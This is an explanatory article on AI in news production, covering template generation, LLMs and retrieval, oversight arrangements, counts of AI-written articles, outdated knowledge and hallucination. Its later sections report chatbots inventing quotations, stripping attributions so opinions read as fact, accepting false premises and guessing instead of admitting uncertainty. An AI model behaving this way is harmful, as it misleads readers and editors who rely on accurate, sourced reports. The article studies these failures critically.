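# Human editors and the limits of fully automated AI news

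## How AI news writing works and where people fit in

In automated journalism, software writes news text. Weather forecasts came first, in the 1990s, and the Associated Press (AP), the US news agency, began publishing automated reports on company earnings in 2014, according to *Automated Content Production*, a book chapter based on interviews with newsrooms. Most news organisations that automated their writing in those years used template-based generation, in which rules place figures from a database into sentences that people wrote in advance. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, newsrooms also began using large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and write by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Some newsrooms now publish the results with little or no human checking.

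How much an editor needs to read before publication depends a good deal on whether the newsroom uses templates or an LLM, because a template can state only what its data and rules contain, while an LLM can write anything that reads plausibly.

### Templates

The simplest template is a sentence with gaps. Reuters and Bloomberg send stock traders headlines such as "IBM missed expectations by 0.12: 3.02 versus 3.14." The software takes the figure from the company's earnings release, compares it with the forecast, picks "missed" or "beat" and fills in the numbers.

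Software usually writes longer stories in three steps. It first plans the document by listing the facts that the data would support, ranking them by rules for newsworthiness and putting them in order. Then it chooses words, for example a footballer's full name at the first mention and the surname after that. Finally it fixes the grammar. Editorial judgement is coded mainly into the first two steps. At the *Los Angeles Times*, the city editor decided that Quakebot, the paper's earthquake program, should cover every quake of magnitude 3.0 or more in the Los Angeles area. The program applied that rule to every tremor, and some critics think it writes too many stories about small ones.

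Templates let a small staff cover a great deal. Klackspark, a Swedish site, publishes a report of about a hundred words on every local football match in its province and alerts its reporters when the data contain something unusual. When a girl scored ten goals in one game, a reporter called her, and the interview became one of the site's most-read pieces that week. In Britain, four writers at the Radar news service could produce fifteen templates a week, each of which could generate 250 local versions, for a total of 3,750 stories. *News Automation*, a report from the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, describes automated news as mostly stories that journalists cannot write or don't have time to write.

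### Language models and retrieval

An LLM contains no prewritten sentences and no table of facts. During training, software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts well which token, meaning a word or part of a word, comes next in its training text. To write, the model computes a probability for every token it could add, given all the text so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole article is therefore a product:

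P(article) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two) × …

The product of token probabilities has no term for whether the text is true. After the words "The council voted to", the token "approve" is likely because councils usually approve things. If this council rejected the plan, the model needs a source for that information. Developers train their models further to follow instructions and give accurate answers, which helps a lot, but the models still write by predicting likely tokens.

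A model's training text also stops at some date, its knowledge cutoff, so it contains nothing about last night's meeting. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds documents relevant to a request and gives them to the model. In a typical system, software cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the request the same way, selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the request's, and gives them to the model with an instruction to write from them. Given the minutes of the meeting, the model is more likely to write "reject" than "approve", but it can still write "approve". If the search returns last year's minutes instead, the model will write just as fluently from those.

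### One council story, stage by stage

Suppose a town council votes 7 to 5 to close the public swimming pool. A newsroom has to choose the story, gather sources, then draft, check, approve and publish the article, and correct it if necessary. Software can do some of the work at each stage.

A model can help choose stories by reading every council agenda in the county and flagging the promising items. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, describes prompts that test a document for news values, such as whether it contains anything controversial, surprising or new. An editor may know something the agenda leaves out, for example that two councillors won their seats by pledging to save the local pool.

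The next step is gathering information. Software can transcribe the recording of the meeting and retrieve the minutes and the budget. A reporter can ring the councillor who changed her vote, and can decide that the council's press release is not enough to go on. That press release may itself be partly machine-written. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports that 48% of releases on PR Newswire, a large US distributor, contained AI text in June 2026, according to a count by Pangram Labs, which makes a tool for detecting such text. Some publishers are cutting the reporters who would ask further questions. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that McClatchy, which owns 30 US newspapers, laid off the reporter who covered city hall and schools in Tacoma, Washington. By November the company planned to reorganise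 around AI, according to *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026). A model can still report the vote from the minutes, but if no reporter attended the meeting, nobody at the paper knows what the minutes left out.

An LLM can draft a story and its headline in seconds, while a person may choose the angle. In a story about a closure approved by a divided council, for example, the editor might lead with the closure, the money it saves or the split on the council. Journalists seem to use AI more for tasks such as research than for writing first drafts. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (Ozdemir, 2026) cites a 2025 study of UK journalists in which 56% used AI tools for work at least weekly, with 22% using them for story research and 10% for first drafts.

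At the checking stage, a second model can compare each sentence with the minutes. An editor can do the same, and can also ask whether the story is fair to the five who lost. At the approval stage, software can block a draft that fails a test, but a newsroom may reserve the decision to publish for a person. Publication is then mostly mechanical, but correction is less so. If the council complains that the pool closes next year, not this year, software can replace the sentence wherever it appears, but somebody has to judge whether the complaint is right and what to tell people who read the first version.

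News organisations divide these stages between people and software in four broad ways. In fully automated publication, machine-written text is published without anyone examining it first. With a human on the loop, text still goes out automatically, but a person monitors it and can correct or withdraw it. With a human in the loop, a person must act before publication, for example by approving or changing the text. Interactive design lets the journalist make choices during the work, such as sources and angle, rather than only approve a finished text.

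| Stage | Full automation | Human on the loop | Human in the loop | Interactive design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the story | Software | Software | Software or editor | Journalist, with suggestions |
| Gathering sources | Software | Software | Software or reporter | Journalist selects from what software finds |
| Drafting | Software | Software | Software | Journalist and software in turn |
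| Checking | Software, if anyone | Software before release, a person after | Editor, often with software | Journalist during the work, then editor |
| Approval | Nobody | Nobody | Editor | Editor or journalist |
| Publication | Automatic | Automatic | After approval | After approval |
| Correction | No one assigned to watch | The person monitoring | Editor | Editor or journalist |

Real newsrooms don't fit neatly into these columns. An editor who approves a story every thirty seconds is in the loop, since nothing is published without her approval, but she cannot be checking much.

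### Why some news can go out unread

*Automated Content Production* found that full automation, from data to publication, had gained ground only in finance. Traders pay for speed, and waiting for an editor would remove much of the value. Speed alone would not justify publishing errors, but there is a better argument for full automation, which is that editors can check the templates weeks before the stories are published. An editor who reads a template and tests it on extreme values has in effect read most of what it will ever produce. An LLM can't be checked this way in advance. Reading a thousand of its stories gives an estimate of how often it errs, but doesn't show whether the next one contains an error.

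Templates also copy and calculate reliably. Lisa Gibbs, the AP business editor who helped introduce the automated earnings reports, said they had a lower error rate than human reporters because software makes no typing or arithmetic mistakes. Once an engineer fixes a faulty rule, the fix applies to every later story. The BBC chose this type of system for its stories on the 2019 UK election results. Reiter, a specialist in language generation, wrote that accuracy was paramount for these stories and that the subject experts wanted control. Without automation, such stories would often not be written at all. Andreas Graefe's *Guide to Automated Journalism* recommends automation where readers want facts quickly and care little about the narration, or where nobody covered the subject before.

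Templates fail when the data are wrong or when something happens that the rules don't cover. In July 2015 an automated AP story reported that Netflix's share price had fallen when it had risen, because the company had split each share into seven and the software had no rule for stock splits. In June 2017 Quakebot reported an earthquake that had not happened, because a date error at the US Geological Survey had triggered a false alert. Both programs worked as designed. News agencies have tried to limit such errors by stopping the software when something looks unusual. The AP's system alerts an editor to extreme values, such as a 90% fall in a share price. The Norwegian News Agency decided not to publish automated reports on football matches with anything exceptional about them, though someone still has to work out in advance what counts as exceptional.

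Publishing automated stories without human review is defensible when the data contain everything the story needs, the data source is reliable, unusual values stop publication, and a mistake would do little harm before someone corrected it. A report of the pool vote's result might meet these conditions if the council published its votes as data, but an account of why the councillors voted as they did would not.

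In 2019 the computer scientist Anya Belz compared two services that published stories without human editing of the finished text (*Fully Automatic Journalism*). Radar filled templates from public datasets, though editors added local information to its stories. Monok, a Swedish company, extracted sentences from existing news articles and had a neural network rewrite them. Belz warned that bias could pass from the source data into the stories, and that automatic selection could leave out context and so mislead readers even when the numbers were correct. She also objected to newspapers running automated stories under human bylines. All of these problems can arise without an LLM, and accurate data fixes only some of them.

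Belz's two cases also show how much the method matters. *AI-powered journalism*, an article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, reports that Monok's software had turned "7 years-old" into "70 years-old" and a "Palestinian Harvard student" into a Greek one. A template that copies an age from a database cannot make that kind of mistake, so the article treats human checking as less necessary for Radar, which uses templates. It also reports that human editors caught both of Monok's errors before publication. This seems to conflict with Belz's account of a service that ran without human editors, though the practice may have varied. Belz advised editors at the time to check automatically generated news carefully, for missing context as well as for errors.

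### How much published news is AI-written

The most detailed count for newspapers comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025, and ran each one through Pangram, a commercial detector that labels a text human-written, mixed or AI-generated. It flagged 9.1% of them, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Weather articles had the highest rate, at 27.7%, while crime and war were each around 5%. The detector flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish.

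These numbers depend on AI detectors, which look for statistical traces in text. Some, like Pangram, are classifiers that learn from examples of human and machine text. Others, like Binoculars, measure how predictable a text is to language models. Both kinds measure resemblance, so they can mistake human writing for AI writing, but for a large collection the error can be small enough not to matter. An outside test cited by Russell and colleagues found that Pangram wrongly flagged 0.08% of human texts. At that rate, it would produce about 150 false alarms in a collection of this size, far fewer than the 17,059 articles it flagged. Some of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, so a check with a rival detector is useful. They ran GPTZero on a thousand of the articles, and it agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's human labels but only 78.4% of its AI labels, probably because the two products treat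 mixed text differently. The true share could therefore be somewhat lower or higher than 9%, but it is very unlikely to be near zero.

For a single article, a detector's verdict is much weaker evidence. A "mixed" label can mean that a model wrote half the story or that it polished a reporter's draft. In one *Calexico Chronicle* article that Pangram labelled human-written, the machine-like passage was a quotation that a source had probably supplied ready-made. Above all, a detector cannot show whether an editor read the piece. The 9.1% is the share of articles that contain AI-written text, and the share published without an editor reading them could be far smaller.

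In *Echoes of Automation*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked AI-generated writing in more than 40,000 articles from 2020 to late 2024. About 16,800 were opinion pieces from 25 news outlets in the United States, Britain and Canada, and the rest came from local newspapers, television, radio and other broadcasters. They used three detectors, which they first tested on some 17,000 *Washington Post* articles from before large language models existed, and counted an article as AI-generated only if at least two detectors flagged it. They left out articles under 150 words, which detectors judge poorly. After ChatGPT's release, the share of fully AI-generated opinion pieces rose about tenfold at local outlets and more than eightfold at college papers, but much less at major outlets.

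The tenfold increase starts from a tiny share, so the result may still be small. Most of the few articles that the detectors flagged in the earlier period were probably false alarms, because hardly any newsroom can have been using an LLM for most of that time. Ansari and colleagues also noticed that some of the flagged broadcast and radio items looked like template text, such as weather forecasts. Detectors can therefore confuse template writing with LLM writing, the two techniques that editors most need to keep apart. Still, both studies found the heaviest use at small local outlets, even though they used different detectors and articles.

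Newer counts for news are scarce. The project behind the US newspaper study added articles up to 12 June 2026 and re-scored the whole collection with a newer version of Pangram, but AI News Audit's *Updates* (2026), which announced the changes, gives no new overall share. Ozdemir estimated that LLMs had rewritten or revised about 2.5% of articles at three large Turkish outlets between 2023 and 2026. His detector, trained on 2021 articles and ChatGPT's rewrites of them, was wrong about 3% of the time in testing. False alarms alone could produce a figure of 2.5%, so the outlets may have used almost no AI.

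The most widely circulated 2026 figures describe the web in general, not journalism. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They combined detectors and corrected for errors, using pages from before 2022 to estimate each detector's false positive rate. The share ranged from 11.6% on the most linked-to sites to 27.5% on the least, which resembles the gap between large and small newspapers. The research firm Graphite estimated that around half of new online articles are mainly AI-written, as reported in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Graphite's figure is not directly comparable because it leaves out older pages and counts only articles and lists. Both estimates use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Many newspapers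 have paywalls, and Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), which used the same archive, cautions that it probably underrepresents such sites.

Some sites exist only to publish machine-written text. In March 2026, NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, counted more than 3,000 "AI content farms", which publish news and other information to earn advertising money or spread propaganda. NewsGuard uses this count to advertise a product it sells.

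## Outdated knowledge

A statement can be true when a developer collects a model's training text and false by the time a newsroom publishes it. Ministers resign, benefit rates rise and appeal courts overturn convictions. When an LLM repeats the old version, the error can be hard to notice because the statement is not invented and matches many genuine articles.

Suppose the newsroom covering the swimming-pool vote asks its writing tool for a paragraph of background on the council. Ruth Marlow led the council for six years until she resigned last week, and her deputy, David Pell, took over. The tool writes, "The council, led by Ruth Marlow, has been looking for savings since the spring." The tool would name Pell instead only if it ran a search, the search index held a page about the change, that page ranked near the top, and the model used what the page said.

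### Why the old name comes first

The model's training text ended months before Marlow resigned. It may contain hundreds of passages that identify her as the leader and none that identify Pell as the leader, so her name is the likely continuation of "The council, led by". Putting today's date in the request helps only a little, because the model can then infer that its information may be old, but neither the date nor the training text identifies her replacement.

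A change that came shortly before the cutoff can go wrong in the same way. If Marlow had resigned a month before the training text ended, there would be six years of articles about her leadership and four weeks of articles about Pell's. Web pages also linger, which makes the imbalance worse. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured the effect with 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles. They collected a version of each article for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and tested which month's versions several open models predicted best. Their measure was perplexity:

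perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token i, given all earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and lower perplexity means that the model predicts the text better. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia.

For some models, the effective cutoff was years earlier than the stated one. The developers of RedPajama had included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's effective cutoff fell in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched its training text and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in it were versions from before 2023. Recent crawls of the web had picked up old copies, and the software that removes duplicates had missed many of them because they differed slightly. Models trained on an older dataset, the Pile, matched their stated date closely, partly because its makers had deliberately included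 their Wikipedia copy three times. The stated date also held up for *New York Times* articles, which seldom change once published. The gap therefore mainly affects pages that people keep updating, such as an entry on who runs a council.

All of these models are old now, and the leading developers do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap is today. A newsroom should treat a stated cutoff as the latest date the training data could cover, and expect patchy coverage of the year or so before it.

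### When the tool doesn't search

Some tools run a search for every request. In others, the model decides whether to search, and it is more likely to do so when a request looks like news. "Who voted against the pool closure last night?" obviously needs a search, but background on a town council does not look urgent, so the model may write it from training alone. The result is fluent and has no source attached, and an editor who missed a recent council resignation has no particular reason to question it.

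Chatbots are much less accurate about the news when they don't search the web. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots multiple-choice questions about the day's news in the United States and Canada, with and without web search. Accuracy was 89–97% with search and 51–61% without it, still well above the 20% expected from guessing among the five options. Many stories are new developments in a familiar subject, and a model can often infer the answer from what came before, which is also how it arrives at Marlow's name.

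Chatbots make this mistake with much better-known people. In a trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about claims it was checking. Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced the false statement that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. The error might have come from training text or an old web page, and a reader could not have told which from the answer.

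### When the search returns an old page

A search can return only pages in its index. The local paper may have reported Pell's appointment behind a paywall, or it may block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages for indexing. The council's own website may still list Marlow. When the index lacks the newer report, the tool retrieves the best of the old pages, and the background paragraph links to a real article or even an official source. The link makes the error look better checked than it would without one.

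Even if the index holds the new page, an old one can rank above it, because retrieval usually ranks passages by similarity of meaning, which does not favour newer text. A 2023 article headlined "Council leader Ruth Marlow defends cuts" may be closer in meaning to a request about the council's leadership and finances than a three-line notice of her resignation. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for the effect of outdated information on retrieval systems, found that searches which were good at finding relevant documents also returned outdated ones more than half the time. The outdated documents damaged the answers far more than merely distracting passages did.

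The tool may also copy the tense of an old article. If the 2023 piece reported that Marlow "is preparing" a budget, which was correct at the time, the tool may write that she is preparing one now.

Developers can rank documents partly by date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested a ranking that combined relevance, recency and signs that one document had replaced another. When the dates were accurate, it reduced the rate at which outdated documents spoiled correct answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. Dates on news sites often don't show how old the information is, since correcting a spelling can give a page today's date.

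### When the model has the right page, or thinks an old one is right

Even if the search returns the report of Pell's appointment, the model may override it. In 8.2% of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues classified, a chatbot replaced what it had retrieved with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share was 21.2%. In the council story, the model might write "deputy leader David Pell", using his title throughout the training text. If the search returns both old and new pages, the model may blend them into "Pell, who has led the council for six years". That version is the easiest for an editor to catch, because other parts of the story are likely to contradict it.

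Models can also follow documents too readily. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and online platform rules where the correct answer had changed. They asked each question without a document and, if the model answered correctly, asked again with one outdated document attached. With that document, a Llama model got 30% of these questions wrong and a Qwen model got 37% wrong. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The same models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, so they used evidence well but were poor at judging whether it still applied. Both are older open models, but in a stress test of the much stronger GPT-5.5, a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that the model had previously got right.

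None of the questions concerned news, so the percentages may not apply to it. The effect of the instruction is still a problem for newsrooms, because telling a model to write only from the documents supplied is a standard way to stop it inventing things, and it also makes an outdated document more dangerous. The council story is a harder case than Ahmed's experiment, where the models already had the right answer. Both the training text and the old article name Marlow, so the model has no conflict to resolve.

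In one part of the study, the researchers showed models the same old document for 50 cases and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked, so that the document was sometimes still valid and sometimes not. Changing the date made only a modest difference. Once the researchers specified in the prompt when the old evidence had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. For a newsroom, a line reading "Ruth Marlow, council leader until last Tuesday" is therefore a much better input than a 2023 article with its date at the top. A news desk could keep a list of such lines for the offices it names most often, if someone has the job of updating it.

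### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact has since tested outdated answers more systematically. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its fact checkers and data scientists asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Staff then annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some were simple factual queries, and others covered contested civic topics, such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

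Full Fact judged the answers on five criteria:

- factuality, or whether the claims were accurate and represented the evidence correctly;
- transparency about sources and uncertainty;
- timeliness, which covers both whether the information was current and whether the model recognised that its knowledge might be stale;
- consistency, meaning materially the same answer over time and across different wordings of the question;
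- civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation.

The models gave reliable, accurate answers to many of the questions, and none repeated the core misinformation surrounding the more sensitive civic topics. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Full Fact pointed out that such errors have real consequences when the facts concern people's rights or entitlements. Several models also presented rules that applied in one UK nation as if they applied in all four. A newsroom in Cardiff or Belfast would find this as troublesome as an outdated rule. The two errors have much the same cause, since a page can be accurate for some readers and wrong for others.

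The chatbots were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Even a few such failures matter to a newsroom, because they give editors less reason to expect that a chatbot that answers correctly one day will do so the next.

The benchmark shows that leading models still gave outdated answers in late 2026 on subjects that newspapers cover every week. It can't show how often chatbots are out of date in general, because it has only 22 questions and the result depends heavily on which ones Full Fact chose.

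OpenAI and Google objected to the earlier trial, in which Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months, most of them about images and video. OpenAI said Full Fact had tested ChatGPT through its API, which lets other software use a model, rather than the normal consumer product. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and the developer channel did not represent how most people use AI. It retested the claims on the Gemini website, where the chatbot "consistently debunked" them. Both objections are fair with regard to the public's experience, but newsrooms that build their own tools often use an API too, and may keep an older model running for months because replacing it means testing everything again. Full Fact's set-up may have been more realistic for those newsrooms.

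### Six chatbots and the day's news

The study by Suzgun and colleagues is the larger test of current news. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they generated 25 multiple-choice questions a day from each of six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each question was about a specific detail in an article, such as a figure, a place or a quotation. Six chatbots with web search answered all 2,100 questions, producing 12,600 answers.

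Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini 69.0%. These are high scores for events reported hours earlier, and newer models have appeared since. But the questions were multiple-choice. When the researchers also asked them without answer options on one day in April, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70%. The lower figure is a better guide to how a tool would perform when writing a background paragraph, because it would have no options to choose from.

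Accuracy in Hindi was 79.3%, against 88.9–91.3% for the other five services, and every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Leaving out GPT-4o mini, the error rate was about 16% in Hindi and 5–8% elsewhere, according to *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an account of the study from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The chatbots wrote and understood Hindi well, but their searches tended to miss the Hindi article and return an English page on the same subject. For example, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. A chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%.

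The citations fit this explanation. English Wikipedia was the most-cited site for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet, and nine of the ten most-cited sites overall were mainly in English. Some of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education stories, which the chatbots handled less well in every language. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have biased the searches towards English, so a Hindi newsroom searching from Delhi might get better results.

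Across all languages, the researchers attributed 38.8% of the 1,497 errors to searches that found nothing adequate and 32.7% to searches that found a related source with different details. They attributed only 1.8% to outdated information or confused dates, but consider this an undercount because a chatbot that answers from an older article also counts as having used a different source. Three language models sorted the errors and agreed unanimously on only about half of them, so the exact split is uncertain. The small share of plain misreadings, 3.3%, is more useful for newsrooms because it means that a chatbot with the right article nearly always took the right fact from it.

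That strength depends on the request being accurate. The researchers also altered a detail in some US and Canadian questions, such as by attributing a figure to the wrong organisation. The accuracy of the four chatbots tested fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20% of the time. The test used only 100 altered questions per chatbot, and the researchers invented the errors. But a reporter who types "add some background on council leader Ruth Marlow" has made a similar mistake, and on this evidence the tool may well build on it.

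### Which newsroom tasks are exposed

Full Fact and Suzgun's team tested chatbots answering questions from whatever they knew or could find. Newsroom tools often work from copy a reporter has just filed, so these error rates don't measure errors in published news. A BBC study of chatbots' news answers, which found outdated information among the faults (Tech Brew, 2025), has the same limitation. Editors may also correct some errors before publication, and neither Full Fact nor Suzgun's team measured that.

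Outdated knowledge matters least when the tool only has to rework a finished story. To summarise the pool story, shorten it, translate it or give it a headline, the model needs no search and hardly any knowledge of its own. If the reporter wrote "council leader David Pell", the model only has to copy those words. The low rate of misreadings supports this. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* also supports it, reporting that in fact-checking, models are limited more by access to the right information than by reasoning. A model may still add a job title from its training data that the reporter left out. And if the reporter updates the story at noon, someone or something has to replace the summary written at nine.

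Background paragraphs, context boxes and explainers are much more exposed to outdated knowledge than text based on the day's reporting, because their facts come from elsewhere. They are full of present-tense statements about who holds an office, what the law requires and how much something costs. Busy reporters are also most tempted to delegate these parts to AI, since nothing in them seems to be news.

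Connecting the tool to the newspaper's own archive doesn't necessarily help. The archive is better sourced than the open web, but nearly everything in it is old, and each article was written to be true on the day it appeared. A search for the council's leader might find three hundred articles naming Marlow and two naming Pell. Explainers also stay online, so one that is correct when an editor approves it can be wrong a month later without anyone changing the text.

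## Hallucination and lost attribution

An LLM can be given current, accurate documents and still write something they do not support. Researchers call this hallucination. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the research, separates two kinds of hallucination, text that conflicts with facts about the world and text that departs from the material supplied. A tool that copies "council leader Ruth Marlow" from an old article is faithful to its source but wrong. If the tool adds that the swimming pool opened in 1974 when none of its documents gives a date, it has hallucinated even if 1974 is right, because an editor can't tell without looking it up.

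### Why the right documents aren't enough

A reporter writing up council minutes can point to the line that supports each sentence, but an LLM only predicts likely tokens, so it has no step that links a sentence to its source.

As with outdated facts, a model can favor what it learned in training over the text it was given. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites research in which models had to judge whether a statement followed from a premise. They sometimes relied on whether the statement had appeared in their training text, not on the premise. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) cites a survey that identified this reliance on training data, along with weak grounding in the source, as a recurring cause of hallucination.

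The usual structure of a news story makes hallucination worse. Council stories tend to have a quotation near the top, a paragraph of background and a sentence on what the vote means. If the minutes contain no quotation, a model is still likely to write one, whereas a reporter would ring a councillor. The risk presumably grows when an editor asks for 400 words and the minutes contain only enough material for 150.

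Developers may also have taught models to guess. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. OpenAI researchers have made this argument, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of chatbots' news answers by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The researchers proposed changing the tests to stop penalising uncertainty.

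In NewsGuard's audits, which use false claims about controversial news, ten leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later. Over the same year, the share of responses repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share rose from about 26% to 35%, so the end of refusals would explain about half of the overall increase.

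In 2024 Kalai and Vempala proved that any calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match how often it is right, must hallucinate at some minimum rate on certain classes of facts. The proof concerns facts that a model recalls from training, so it doesn't show that a model must misreport meeting minutes it can read, though people sometimes cite it to show that hallucination is inevitable.

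Summarising can also remove attribution. Cutting a story from 600 words to 60 means dropping whatever seems least important, and phrases such as "according to the finance officer" are easy to drop because the sentence still makes sense without them. Human editors drop them too, but a good editor knows which ones the story needs.

### Four kinds of unsupported claim

Suppose the minutes of the pool meeting contain this passage: "The council voted 7 to 5 to close the pool next year. Cllr Reid said the building was beyond repair. Cllr Hale asked to see the survey. The finance officer estimated a saving of £310,000 a year." The newsroom's tool could misreport this passage in four ways.

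A model can invent a fact, such as an opening date. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports, many of the figures in the answer were in neither of the sources it cited. A model can also contradict its source. Gemini told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but according to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. An editor is more likely to catch a contradiction than an invented fact, because a line in the source conflicts with the draft. To catch an invented fact, the editor has to search the source and find that the fact is missing.

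An AI system could invent a quotation, for example by having David Pell call the closure "a painful decision". When the BBC asked Perplexity, an AI search service, about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, the answer included two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere. Perplexity also changed the Unite union leader's phrase "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation" to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". This would be acceptable as a paraphrase, but Perplexity put it in quotation marks. AI systems can also attribute real words to the wrong person, as when ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a remark by his economy minister. Errors of this kind do get into print, including a false quotation attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre.

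The third possibility is an unsupported interpretation, such as "The vote exposed deep divisions on the council." A reporter who attended the meeting might fairly write that, but the minutes record only a 7–5 vote and a question about a survey. Perplexity described Donald Trump's method for setting tariffs as "politically motivated", a description found in neither of the articles it cited from the German broadcaster ZDF. ChatGPT called the same method "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word.

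Finally, the tool could write, "The building is beyond repair, and closing it will save £310,000 a year." Both claims come from the minutes, but one was a councillor's opinion and the other an official's estimate. This is attribution drift, in which a named source's claim becomes a statement of fact in the article's own voice. When Czech Radio asked Copilot what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history. Its source was an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra. Copilot also gave Radio-Canada the White House's account of how the tariffs worked as if it were undisputed, although several economists had disputed it.

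An editor who compares the draft with the minutes can easily miss attribution drift, because "beyond repair" appears in both. The draft leaves out "Cllr Reid said". Without those words, readers can't consider whether Reid has a reason to want the pool closed, and they won't learn that Hale had asked for the evidence. If Reid had accused a contractor of fraud, the same omission would mean the newspaper was making the accusation itself.

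AI assistants can also wrongly attribute opinions to the news organisation that reported them. When asked whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among his critics, although SVT had only reported what critics said.

### Three hundred documents on the TikTok ban

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos ran the closest test of these errors in a reporter's own work. They collected 300 documents on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States (150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers), as a reporter might for a long investigation. They then put five questions to three tools: ChatGPT running GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from uploaded documents and cites passages in them.

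The broadest question was about the dominant arguments for a ban. The most specific required a point-by-point account of the arguments in one Supreme Court case, with page numbers for the testimony. The researchers asked each question with 10, 100 and all 300 documents. They chose the smaller sets at random, except that every set included the two documents named in one of the questions. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so it gave 10 responses and the other two tools gave 15 each. Gemini took in the whole collection at once, about 923,000 tokens, while ChatGPT and NotebookLM retrieved passages from it.

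One of the researchers checked the 40 responses sentence by sentence and graded each hallucination as mild, moderate or alarming. Twelve responses, or 30%, contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM. Half of the hallucinations were moderate, meaning clearly false but plausible, and 14% were alarming. In one alarming case, ChatGPT presented the proposed ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, though the document it cited did not say so.

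Most of the errors were interpretive. The tools described documents in ways the text did not support, for example by saying that a court filing was "intended for legal practitioners". They also dropped attributions, turning a senator's opinion at a hearing into a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. Sometimes a tool hedged with "is seen as" without saying who held that view. All three tools made both kinds of error, whether they retrieved passages or read everything. Names and numbers were mostly right, although the researchers also found several fabricated quotations and a wrongly expanded acronym.

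Hagar and colleagues concluded that the usual advice to check the facts is not enough. They want journalists to ask whether a document makes an argument or only mentions the topic, who made each claim, and whether the text supports the tool's description of it. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper on medical notes, describes a similar pattern in which newer models tend to produce plausible but unverifiable statements, while older ones made things up outright.

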